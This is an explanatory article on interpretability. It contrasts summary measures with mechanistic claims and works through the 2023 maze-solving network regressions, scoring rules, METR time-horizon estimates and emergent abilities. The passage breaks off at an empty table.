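# Summary measures and mechanistic claims in explaining neural network behaviour

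## Two kinds of claim about a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Programmers choose the operations, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used in them, called parameters, by gradually adjusting them to improve the outputs. Nobody writes down how the trained network solves its task, and people can learn almost nothing about this by reading the parameters one by one. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what neural networks do and how.

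Claims about a neural network can describe its outputs or its processing, and people easily confuse the two. A *summary measure* is a quantity that a researcher computes from a network's inputs or outputs because it predicts or condenses what the network does. If a network marks school essays, for instance, the length of an essay might predict its grade quite well. A *mechanistic claim* states which internal parts of a network do what, and in what order, to produce a behaviour. A mechanistic claim about the essay marker might be that one group of parts counts the words and another raises the grade to match. Length could predict the grades well even if no part of the network counts words, since longer essays also tend to have a wider vocabulary, and the network may respond to that.

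### Layers, activations and circuits

Most networks work in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a recursion. The input $x$ counts as layer zero, so $a^{(0)} = x$. Layer $l$ applies its own function to the previous list, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and the last layer's list is the output.

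An *activation* is the number that a component inside the network takes while processing one input. Activations change with the input, whereas parameters stay fixed once training ends. Because the network is software, a researcher can record or overwrite any activation. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see what changes downstream.

A *circuit* is a set of connected internal components that a researcher claims carry out a particular computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give an example from language models in *Mechanistic?*. After the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" with the help of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it. Researchers usually require a circuit to closely reproduce the full network's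 behaviour on a narrow task, a property they call *faithfulness*.

### Two programs that double a number

Two small programs both double whole numbers from 0 to 99. The adding program copies the input into two memory cells, adds them, puts the sum in an output cell and prints it. The look-up program contains a table with a hundred rows. It finds the row whose number matches the input, copies the entry into an output cell and prints it. Both programs print 14 when the input is 7.

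The rule "output is twice the input" predicts the output of both programs perfectly. Philosophers dispute whether such a rule explains anything, but it does not describe the procedure either program uses. More input-output data would not help, because after someone has tried all hundred inputs, nothing remains to observe from outside.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could match in everything they do, and in everything they would have done given other inputs, and still process information differently. He imagined an engineer building a machine that draws inferences from English sentences. The engineer could write inference rules that operate directly on English, or have the machine first translate each sentence into an artificial language with a transparent logical form, which simplifies the rules but adds a translation step. Block was arguing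 against the idea that behaviour alone settles whether something is intelligent, but one can accept his point about processing without taking a side on that.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a paper on what experiments can establish about networks, treats behaviour as weak evidence for claims about how a system computes. It covers both interpretability and audits of AI systems.

Behaviour is weak evidence about which procedure a system uses, but it can rule out a procedure if the rival procedures behave differently somewhere and someone looks there. Given the input 100, the adding program prints 200, while the look-up program has no row to find. The vision scientist David Marr relied on differences like this. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) wrote that algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance. He reported that experiments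 on human perception had ruled out his and Poggio's first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Their second account did better, although both described the same computation.

### The steps of commitment

Several claims lie between a rule that predicts and a description of the procedure. From the least commitment to the most, they are:

1. The measure predicts the output.
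2. Changing the measure in the input changes the output.
3. A researcher can read the measure from the activations.
4. The network uses the measure.
5. A stated procedure computes the measure and uses it.

Suppose each number reaches the doubling program on a form that also carries a serial number, and the two numbers match in every record so far. Then "twice the serial number" predicts the output exactly as well as "twice the input", so the records give no reason to prefer either rule.

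**Changing the input.** Given a form with the number 7 and the serial number 30, the program prints 14, so its output depends on the number and not on the serial number. Real inputs are harder to change one feature at a time. For example, it takes some care to lengthen an essay without also changing its vocabulary. The test also doesn't show how the program works inside, since both programs pass it.

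**Reading the activations.** Now the researcher opens the memory and looks for a cell that always holds twice the input. Suppose the look-up program also adds the input to itself and writes the sum to a log that no later instruction reads. When the input is 7, the researcher finds 14 in the log, and even the addition that put it there, but the printed answer still comes from the table.

Real systems show the same gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. It also cites language models that encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the concept of representation in brains and artificial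 systems, adds that later parts of a system may respond to a state in a way that does not fit the role the researcher has given it.

Overwriting a cell shows whether the program uses it. If we write 20 into the log, the program still prints 14, so the log doesn't affect the output. If we write 20 into the output cell just before printing, the program prints 20, so that cell does. But overwriting the output cell gives the same result in both programs, so this test can't show whether a program adds or looks up its answer.

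The size of the effect of disabling a part can also mislead, because it reflects both what the part does and how the rest of the system reacts. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the disturbance that sudden silencing causes in downstream circuits. In language models, the measured effect can instead be too small, because later components partly compensate when a researcher switches off an attention head.

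Only a stated procedure predicts what should happen when someone interferes partway through a computation. Given 7, the adding program and the look-up program both print 14. Overwriting one of the adding program's two copies of 7 with 10 makes it print 17, while changing the look-up program's row number from 7 to 10 before it reads the table makes it print 20.

A procedure also includes relations between parts, and establishing them can take several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe work on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements and exists in both hemispheres. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the waiting period ended. Together, the results suggest that either side can hold the movement plan and restore the other, which no experiment on a single side would have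 revealed.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by a related scheme, computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this one case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations makes the model refuse, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new ways of getting around refusals.

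The ladder classifies evidence by kind, and the five steps also classify it by where it was gathered. Predicting an output and reading an activation both yield associations, the first outside the network and the second inside. A researcher can therefore have good interventional evidence about a network's inputs but only correlational evidence about its internals. This makes a maze-solving network a useful example, because researchers did both kinds of work on it in 2023.

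Researchers also do not have to take the steps in order. Switching off a component may show that it matters before anyone knows what it encodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out six levels of claim about the features inside a network, from statistical encoding to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. It likewise warns against reading the levels as a chain of logical implications.

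### Marr's three levels

Many interpretability researchers distinguish a task from a procedure using terms that Marr introduced for the study of vision. His example was a supermarket cash register.

Marr called the top level computational theory. It covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr noted that these conditions together define addition.

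The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm. The register might use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. He had made the same point in an earlier, four-level version of the scheme, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), using the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. A digital computer and an optical system made of a laser and photographic plates can both compute this transform, but the computer uses a fast serial algorithm and the optical system works in parallel.

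In the doubling example, the top level is doubling and the reason for it (perhaps a shop bills every customer for a pair). Adding and looking up belong to the middle level, and the chip belongs to the bottom level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that these are levels of analysis, three questions about one mechanism, and do not run from small parts to larger wholes. They also object to readings that reduce the top level to a statement of the function, without the reason for it. For example, a brain circuit that turns signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position computes an integral because position is the integral of velocity, which is a fact about the world outside the circuit.

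A summary measure may not describe a system even at the top level. Saying that a device computes addition specifies the function it computes, whereas saying that essay length predicts the grade only reports a correlation in the essays examined so far. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes a behaviour from the capacity behind it. A network that separates animals from objects may have formed an abstract category of animal, or it may respond to the backgrounds common in photographs of animals.

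Vilas and colleagues apply the scheme to factual recall. The capacity is to supply "Paris" when given the subject "France" and the relation "capital". One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words that go with France, raises the scores of words that go with capitals, combines the scores and picks the highest. They point out that having the capacity does not establish that a model uses this algorithm, because other algorithms could produce the same capacity.

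The levels fit trained networks imperfectly. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that the scheme becomes trivial without some interpretation, because the whole computation from input to output then counts as "the algorithm". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Philosophers had doubts much earlier, and *Marr's Three Levels* (1991) calls the analysis promising but misleading. The scheme is most dependable for checking whether an explanation describes the task when it should describe the procedure.

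### The meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to separate the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels in an image that most affect a classification. The word has since spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses:

- research that explains a network through its internal causal mechanisms;
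- any research that describes a network's internals;
- work by members of the community that grew up around the term;
- interpretability research of every kind.

From here on, "mechanistic claim" has the causal sense, the narrowest of these. This sense excludes tests of inputs and outputs alone, as well as correlations between activations and behaviour. Some researchers would also require a complete causal path from input to output. That would rule out most early work, including the account of "ABABA" above, which leaves open how the model recognises a repeating pattern. Here, a mechanistic claim can cover part of the path, as long as that part is specified.

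A mechanistic claim requires more than finding a component that matters. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a component with a causal effect on the behaviour but do not specify what operation it performs.

### Declaring the kind of claim in advance

The website Mechanistic Validity proposes one remedy: before the analysis, researchers declare which kind of explanation an experiment will support, what evidence that kind requires, and what more they would need for a stronger claim. It lists seven kinds, extending Marr's three levels mainly by dividing the implementation level into four: which components take part, how they connect, what their activations look like statistically, and what function each one performs. The three higher kinds cover what information the network encodes, what procedure it follows, and what problem it solves and why.

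The site applies this to a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with "Anna". A list of the attention heads involved is a map. The claim that some heads mark the repeated name, others suppress it and others copy the remaining name describes a procedure. Experiments on the heads do not answer the further question of whether picking out the recipient is a separate problem within language, with its own reasons for having this solution.

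A declaration can also include numerical thresholds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing these before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed and nobody can quietly restate it in a weaker form.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to state in their papers whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it depends on, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten well-known papers. Eight of the ten, wholly or in part, used a good score on some validation measure in place of these assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts illustrate the practice but don't measure how common it is. Their follow-up on thirty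 papers adds less than it seems to, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the body of a paper.

Declaring in advance what an experiment tests is in some tension with exploratory work. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat even the choice of what to study, whether single units, circuits or patterns across many units, as a hypothesis that later results may overturn. The two demands are compatible if a declaration applies to one experiment rather than a whole line of research. A researcher who happens to notice the addition in the look-up program's log can suspect that the program doubles numbers by adding. Before the next experiment, the researcher should state that it tests a claim about procedure and that overwriting the log should change what the program prints.

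## Predicting the choices of a maze-solving network

In 2023 a group of researchers studied a neural network that moves a mouse through a maze containing a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it for earlier work. The group picked it because it behaved oddly outside its training conditions, and because people can easily follow what happens in a maze.

Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) published the first results in March in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. A month later, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) redid the statistics more thoroughly in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published the full account in October, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. All three concern or lead up to work on the network's internal channels, but the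 statistics use only the mazes and the mouse's behaviour.

### The network and its training

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze, including the mouse and the cheese, and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The game draws an action at random according to these probabilities, moves the mouse and passes the network a new picture. The network has no memory, so each output depends only on the current picture.

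The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the grid around the smaller ones. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest route connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner.

Langosco and colleagues trained the network with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The mouse earned ten points for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million time steps, and in every maze the cheese lay within the top-right 5×5 squares. When the group trained a new network in the same way, the mouse eventually reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

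During this training, a mouse that heads for the top right is usually also heading for the cheese. In the test mazes the cheese can be anywhere, so heading for the top right may not lead to it. The mouse goes to the cheese in some of these mazes, and in others it ignores the cheese and heads for the top right. Sometimes it reaches neither, so the statistics below record only whether it got the cheese.

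Some test mazes are uninformative because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose. In the other mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split. The researchers call the place where they split the *decision square*, and they tried to predict what happens in mazes that have one.

### The first regression

After watching videos of the mouse, Turner and colleagues suspected that three distances mattered: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner. Each can be measured in a straight line or in steps along the maze's corridors, and "the corner" can mean the top-right square or the whole 5×5 area. These variations, plus one variable based on the cheese's coordinates, gave eleven candidates.

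They combined the candidates using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Each $x$ is a measurement of the maze, such as a distance, and fitting sets the coefficients $b$. A negative coefficient on a distance means a longer distance lowers the predicted probability of "cheese" if the other variables stay the same. The formula predicts "cheese" when that probability exceeds one half. The version used here penalises large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful variables towards zero.

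The researchers fitted the formula on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. They removed variables one at a time and kept the four whose removal lowered accuracy on the test mazes. With those four, held-out accuracy (the share of correct predictions on cases not used for fitting) was 83.3%. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 69.1% accurate. Because the test mazes also guided the choice of variables, 83.3% is probably slightly too high.

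Three of the four coefficients were negative, as expected. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The fourth coefficient was unexpectedly positive. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese the farther the decision square was from the 5×5 area, although the same variable had a negative coefficient when used alone. Turner and colleagues wrote that this confused them.

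A reader, Dan Braun, warned them against interpreting the coefficients of correlated variables, since even the signs can mislead. The April follow-up was largely an attempt to deal with this problem.

### Eleven variables, one at a time

For the follow-up, the researchers ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and, according to Mini and colleagues, those with cheese in the training area, which left 5,239. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these. Because this is a new baseline, accuracies from the two analyses are not directly comparable.

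Grietzer and Turner then fitted a separate regression for each of the eleven variables. They fitted each regression on a random 80% of the data, tested it on the remaining 20%, and averaged its accuracy over 1,000 such splits.

| Variable used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to 5×5 area, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
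| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to 5×5 area, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to corner square, steps | 73.2% |
| *Always predict "cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Size of the cheese's coordinates | 71.3% |
| Decision square to corner square, straight line | 71.2% |
| Decision square to corner square, steps | 70.9% |
| Decision square to 5×5 area, steps | 70.8% |
| Decision square to 5×5 area, straight line | 70.8% |

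Six variables beat the baseline, all with negative coefficients. Together they reached 84.1% accuracy. A regression with only three of them reached 82.4%. Those three were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square and the two distances from the decision square to the cheese.

With an accuracy of 82.4%, the formula is wrong in about 920 of the 5,239 mazes. Some of these errors may be due to chance, because the game draws each action at random and the researchers ran each maze only once. Even someone who knew the network's exact probabilities would sometimes predict the wrong outcome. Repeated runs of the same maze would show how much of the error is chance.

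### Correlated distances

Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line. Across the mazes, the two distances have a correlation of 0.886, where 1 would mean that either could be calculated exactly from the other with a linear formula. When predictors are this strongly correlated, which statisticians call collinearity, the data provide much information about their combined effect but little about how much each contributes.

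The usual gauge is the variance inflation factor. For variable $j$ it is

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in variable $j$ that the other variables can predict. For two variables with a correlation of 0.886, $R^2$ is about 0.785 and the factor is about 4.65. The variance of each coefficient is then 4.65 times what it would be without the correlation, so its margin of error is a little over twice as wide. (The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and a rough guide for logistic regression.) The researchers treated anything above 4 as a warning.

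The table lists the factors and their regression coefficients from Grietzer and Turner and from Mini and colleagues, first with all six variables and then with three.

| Distance | VIF among six | Coefficient among six | VIF among three | Coefficient among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 107.96 | −2.522 | 1.05 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 5.43 | −1.200 | 4.64 | −0.577 |
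| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 5.16 | −0.523 | 4.66 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to corner square, steps | 7.88 | +1.142 | | |
| Cheese to 5×5 area, straight line | 107.52 | +0.282 | | |
| Cheese to 5×5 area, steps | 8.01 | −0.003 | | |

(The October paper prints the −0.523 without its minus sign. This is probably a misprint, because the paper also states that this coefficient never changed sign.)

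The factors near 108 arise because the distance to the corner square and the distance to the area around it are almost the same number. With only three variables, the distance from the cheese to the corner is nearly independent of the other two, so its coefficient is fairly trustworthy. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are still correlated, which makes their separate coefficients less reliable. When Mini and colleagues refit the three-variable regression on a smaller set of about 550 mazes, the coefficients changed from −0.577 for steps and −0.516 for the straight line to −0.348 and −0.745. Both pairs add up to −1.093, but which distance appears to matter more depends on the set of mazes used.

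To decide which variables to trust, Grietzer and Turner checked whether each coefficient kept the sign it had when the variable was used alone. The coefficients of the three variables in the smaller regression did, while the others shrank to almost nothing or changed sign. The researchers repeated this check on 2,000 random splits and on 200 random subsets of the variables. In the subsets, the coefficients of the two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign. The coefficient of the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times according to the April post, but the October paper reports no changes for any of the three.

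A changed sign is weaker evidence against a variable than this procedure assumes. For example, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner has a coefficient of +1.142 in the larger regression. Because the mazes have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so its length is the number of steps from the cheese to the decision square plus the number from there to the corner. The regression already includes the first distance, so the coefficient measures the effect of the second. The mouse gets the cheese more often when the corner is more steps from the decision square, which seems natural and fits the positive coefficient that had confused the researchers in March.

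Other results from the April post agree with this reading. When Grietzer and Turner added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to their three variables, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. When they also added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 area, accuracy rose only slightly further, to 84.5%. This distance had a coefficient of +1.239, and the coefficient on the steps fell from +1.099 to +0.038, as one would expect if the two variables carried much the same information. Grietzer and Turner preferred not to interpret either variable because they could think of no intuitive mechanism, so they may have discarded a real influence.

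### Small differences in accuracy

Another way to judge a variable is to remove it and see how much accuracy falls. Accuracy was 82.4% with all three variables. It fell to 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner, to 81.9% without the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance between them.

The last two losses are small partly because each distance can substitute for the other. The distance from the cheese to the corner scores 77.3% by itself, so the two distances from the decision square to the cheese together add about five points.

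Losses this small may also be luck. If a formula is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent mazes, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.824 \times 0.176}{5239}} \approx 0.0053$$

or about half a percentage point. One random split tests only about 1,050 mazes, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points. Averaging over many splits helps, but the splits reuse the same mazes, so half a point is about the best one can hope for. An improvement of 11 points over the baseline is far outside this range. A loss of 0.5 or 0.7 points is not.

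However, comparing each loss with the standard error of a single accuracy is too crude, because both formulas are tested on the same mazes and a batch of hard mazes lowers both accuracies. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the mazes where exactly one formula is right. Suppose only the full formula is right in $b$ mazes and only the reduced formula is right in $c$. If the two were equally good, $b-c$ would typically be no larger than about $\sqrt{b+c}$.

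A loss of 0.5 points corresponds to about 26 mazes. If the two formulas differed on 100 mazes, split 63 to 37, the gap of 26 would be 2.6 times $\sqrt{100}$, which is decent evidence that the dropped variable helps. If they differed on 400, split 213 to 187, the same gap would be 1.3 times $\sqrt{400}$ and could easily be chance. We can't distinguish these cases from the overall accuracies, which are identical in both.

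Grietzer and Turner had a better check in fresh data from a second batch of 10,000 runs. Most of the patterns appeared again, but removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy. They named this as their biggest source of doubt about that variable.

Results from related networks support the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-variable regression to 13 networks, including the main one. Langosco and colleagues had trained these networks with cheese areas of different sizes. The coefficients for the steps to the cheese and for the distance from the cheese to the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was zero in three networks and positive in one. Each fit used only about 550 mazes, so some of this variation is noise.

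The doubtful variable, visual closeness to the cheese, is also the most interesting one, because a mouse trying to reach the cheese quickly would need to know only how many steps away it was. In the April post, Turner regretted having made this variable a headline result in March. The main text of the October paper still concludes that it affects the network's behaviour. Only the appendix words the claim more cautiously, which seems to fit the evidence better.

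### Editing the mazes

The effects of correlated distances are hard to separate statistically, but editing a maze can change one distance without changing the others. Grietzer and Turner redrew walls to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese. They kept the cheese, the decision square and the corner in place, so all the straight-line distances stayed the same. The network reliably became less likely to move towards the cheese.

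This intervention on the input supports a stronger claim than the regressions do, namely that changing the route to the cheese changes what the network does. But a longer corridor also has more turns and a different pattern of walls, and the network might respond to those.

For these edits the researchers had good reason to measure the probability of the first move from the decision square rather than whether the mouse eventually got the cheese. A mouse that set off towards the cheese, took the correct step 98% of the time, and failed for good after any mistake would get the cheese 90% of the time from 5 steps away but only 67% of the time from 20. The number of steps would then predict success even if it had no effect on which way the mouse turned at the decision square. This objection applies to the regressions, which count only whether the mouse got the cheese, but not to the edits.

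Grietzer and Turner also edited mazes to change the distance from the cheese to the corner, and this too changed how often the mouse got the cheese. The influence can be strong. In one maze from the March post, the mouse detours four squares to collect cheese fairly near the top right, while in another it leaves cheese that is only two squares off its path but close to the bottom-left corner.

Edits that change only the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are harder to construct. The researchers tried a few and got mixed results. They suspected the effect would be clearer in the network's raw scores for each action near the decision square, but collecting those would have taken much more work.

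They described all of this as extensive but non-rigorous experience and did not report success rates over a fixed set of edits, so this is not a controlled experiment. But for the number of steps, at least, the edits and the regressions agree.

### The exact formula

A factor that does influence the network may do so in a different form from the one used in the regression. In the comments on the March post, a reader suggested that some of the relationships were curved and that the regression was approximating them with straight lines. Turner replied that he was quite confident that the link between the mouse's choices and the distance from the cheese to the corner was not a statistical artefact, but he did not strongly believe that the network was "literally modulating its decisions on the basis of this exact formalization".

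Monte MacDiarmid, another member of the group, then made heat maps showing how often the mouse found the cheese for each horizontal and vertical offset between the cheese and the corner. The success rate was clearly related to the offset, and the mouse always found the cheese when it lay in the training area, but the rate did not fall linearly with distance. MacDiarmid added that the maps gave no direct evidence of causality. Some of the success rates are also imprecise, because the smallest group had 35 mazes and the standard error of its rate could be as high as 8 percentage points.

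The regressions can rule out some formulas. For example, a network could use the size of the cheese's coordinates as a rough measure of closeness to the top right, without locating the corner of a particular maze. But this measure alone predicts no better than always guessing "cheese", whereas the distance to the actual corner gives 77.3% accuracy. Replacing the corner square with the 5×5 area around it gives 77.5%, a difference of about ten mazes, which is not a good reason to prefer either version.

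## How to choose a summary measure

Before fitting any coefficients, the maze researchers chose to predict whether the mouse got the cheese, to score their formulas by accuracy, to compare them with always guessing "cheese", and to leave out mazes without a decision square. Anyone who fits a summary measure has to make similar decisions, and each can change which measure looks best.

The choice of summary measure depends largely on whether it only has to predict or should also give a clue to the mechanism. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams describes a measure that gave such a clue. In the 1960s, scientists found that species with a thicker renal medulla, the inner region of the kidney, can produce more concentrated urine. The correlation helped them confirm and refine an account of how the kidney does this. Williams argues that the thickness mattered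 only because it pointed to that mechanism.

### The behaviour to predict

Researchers usually judge a network trained with reinforcement learning by its average reward. This works well for simple games. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) gives the example of Pong, where an agent (a network that acts in an environment) can score well only by returning the ball. But in games with many workable strategies, two agents can earn similar rewards in quite different ways.

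Their post explains a study of the same title by Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), who trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares with food, water and predators. An agent normally sees only the 9-by-11 window around it. Food patches run out and refill slowly, so an agent has to find several and return to them to survive. Unlike the maze network, these agents have memory, because some activations carry over from one time step to the next.

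The reward at each step depends on four levels:

$$R = 0.1\times\bigl(1+\text{sign}(\text{health}-5)+\text{sign}(\text{food}-5)+\text{sign}(\text{drink}-5)+\text{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\bigr)$$

The sign function is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5, and an agent with one level below 5 earns 0.3, whichever level it is. An agent that is often thirsty can therefore have the same average reward as one that is often tired. The paper's text says that the reward is positive only when all four levels are above the threshold, which does not match the formula.

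Larger differences appeared when some agents had only a forward-facing view. These agents learned faster at first, but their performance by the end of training was a poor indicator of how differently they behaved. They had explored farther early in training, and they often searched small areas more densely. The reward curves also showed only part of what happened during training. At first, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 training iterations they changed abruptly, travelling farther, balancing food against water and making more tools.

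To learn more about strategy, the researchers had to predict something other than reward. They went back 50 time steps from each time an agent ate and fitted a regression to predict which known patch it would return to. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen more food and eaten less often. They avoided patches where they had met predators, and closeness to water made no clear difference. Like those from the maze regressions, these coefficients summarise choices and do not show how the network makes them.

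The researchers could also use an agent's activations to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, which the 2026 post calls a strong indicator of planning. That seems too strong, because an agent's direction of travel and habitual routes already carry information about where it will be 50 steps later. The researchers based the chance level on average movement per step, which may not account for this. They had also trained the agents to report their own position. When they removed this objective, they could no longer read position from the activations better than chance, so learning to survive was not enough to produce the position signal.

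### The baseline

The baseline in the maze study was a constant guess, which is easy to beat. A new formula should also beat the best existing simple formula.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian followed this advice when they reanalysed data from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. METR predicts a model's success on a task from how long the task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian compared their own formulas with a variant of METR's that did better than the original on 11 of their 12 scores. This made their improvement harder to achieve and more convincing.

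Knowing the best possible score also helps, and researchers can estimate it from repeated runs of the same case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports repeated runs of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

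Task length alone predicts a success rate of roughly 50% for all of these tasks. Someone who knew each task's own success rate would be right every time on two thirds of them and at least half the time on the others, for an accuracy of at least 83%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from differences between tasks that the measure leaves out, and much less from luck. Nguyen and Fithian found that the pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Across 26 AI models, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas about 60% would have been unanimous if the formula had given the right probability for every task.

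### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy counts only whether a predicted probability falls on the correct side of one half, so it can hide a useful variable. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese 60% of the time in wide mazes and 90% of the time in narrow ones, and half the mazes are wide. Always guessing "cheese" is 75% accurate. Knowing the width does not improve accuracy, because "cheese" is still the better guess in both kinds of maze.

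Log loss does register the difference. If $p_i$ is the probability that a formula gave to what actually happened in case $i$, then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i$$

Log loss is measured here in bits. A prediction of 99% has a loss of 0.01 bits if it comes true and 6.6 bits if it does not, while a prediction of 51% has a loss of about one bit either way. In the example, predicting 75% for every maze gives an expected log loss of 0.81 bits per maze. Predicting 60% or 90%, depending on width, lowers this to 0.72 bits.

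In the maze study, five of the eleven variables were no more accurate than the baseline when used alone. They may be useless, or they may shift the probability of getting the cheese without often pushing it below one half. Accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it was a poor reason to drop the variables.

Log loss and the Brier score are both *strictly proper* scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Its penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1, but log loss is infinite if a formula gives zero probability to something that then happens. A single mislabelled case can therefore make the average log loss infinite, so the Brier score is safer for data that may contain labelling errors.

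Sometimes only one point on a curve matters. If people will use a formula to find tasks on which an AI model succeeds at least 80% of the time, it makes sense to score the formula at that threshold. Nguyen and Fithian do this with a score that gives a penalty of 0.8 when the formula predicts a chance of success above 80% and the run fails, and 0.2 when it predicts a chance below 80% and the run succeeds. The expected penalties for predicting above and below 80% are equal exactly when the true chance is 80%. The Brier score is twice the average of such scores over all thresholds, so it measures the whole curve.

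### Apparently sudden abilities

A badly chosen score can also create a pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and models above a certain size scored far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Many readers worried that new abilities might appear without warning as companies trained larger models.

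In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that apparent jumps in models' abilities often came from how those abilities were scored. If a model has to write a ten-symbol answer and gets each symbol right independently with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
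|---|---|
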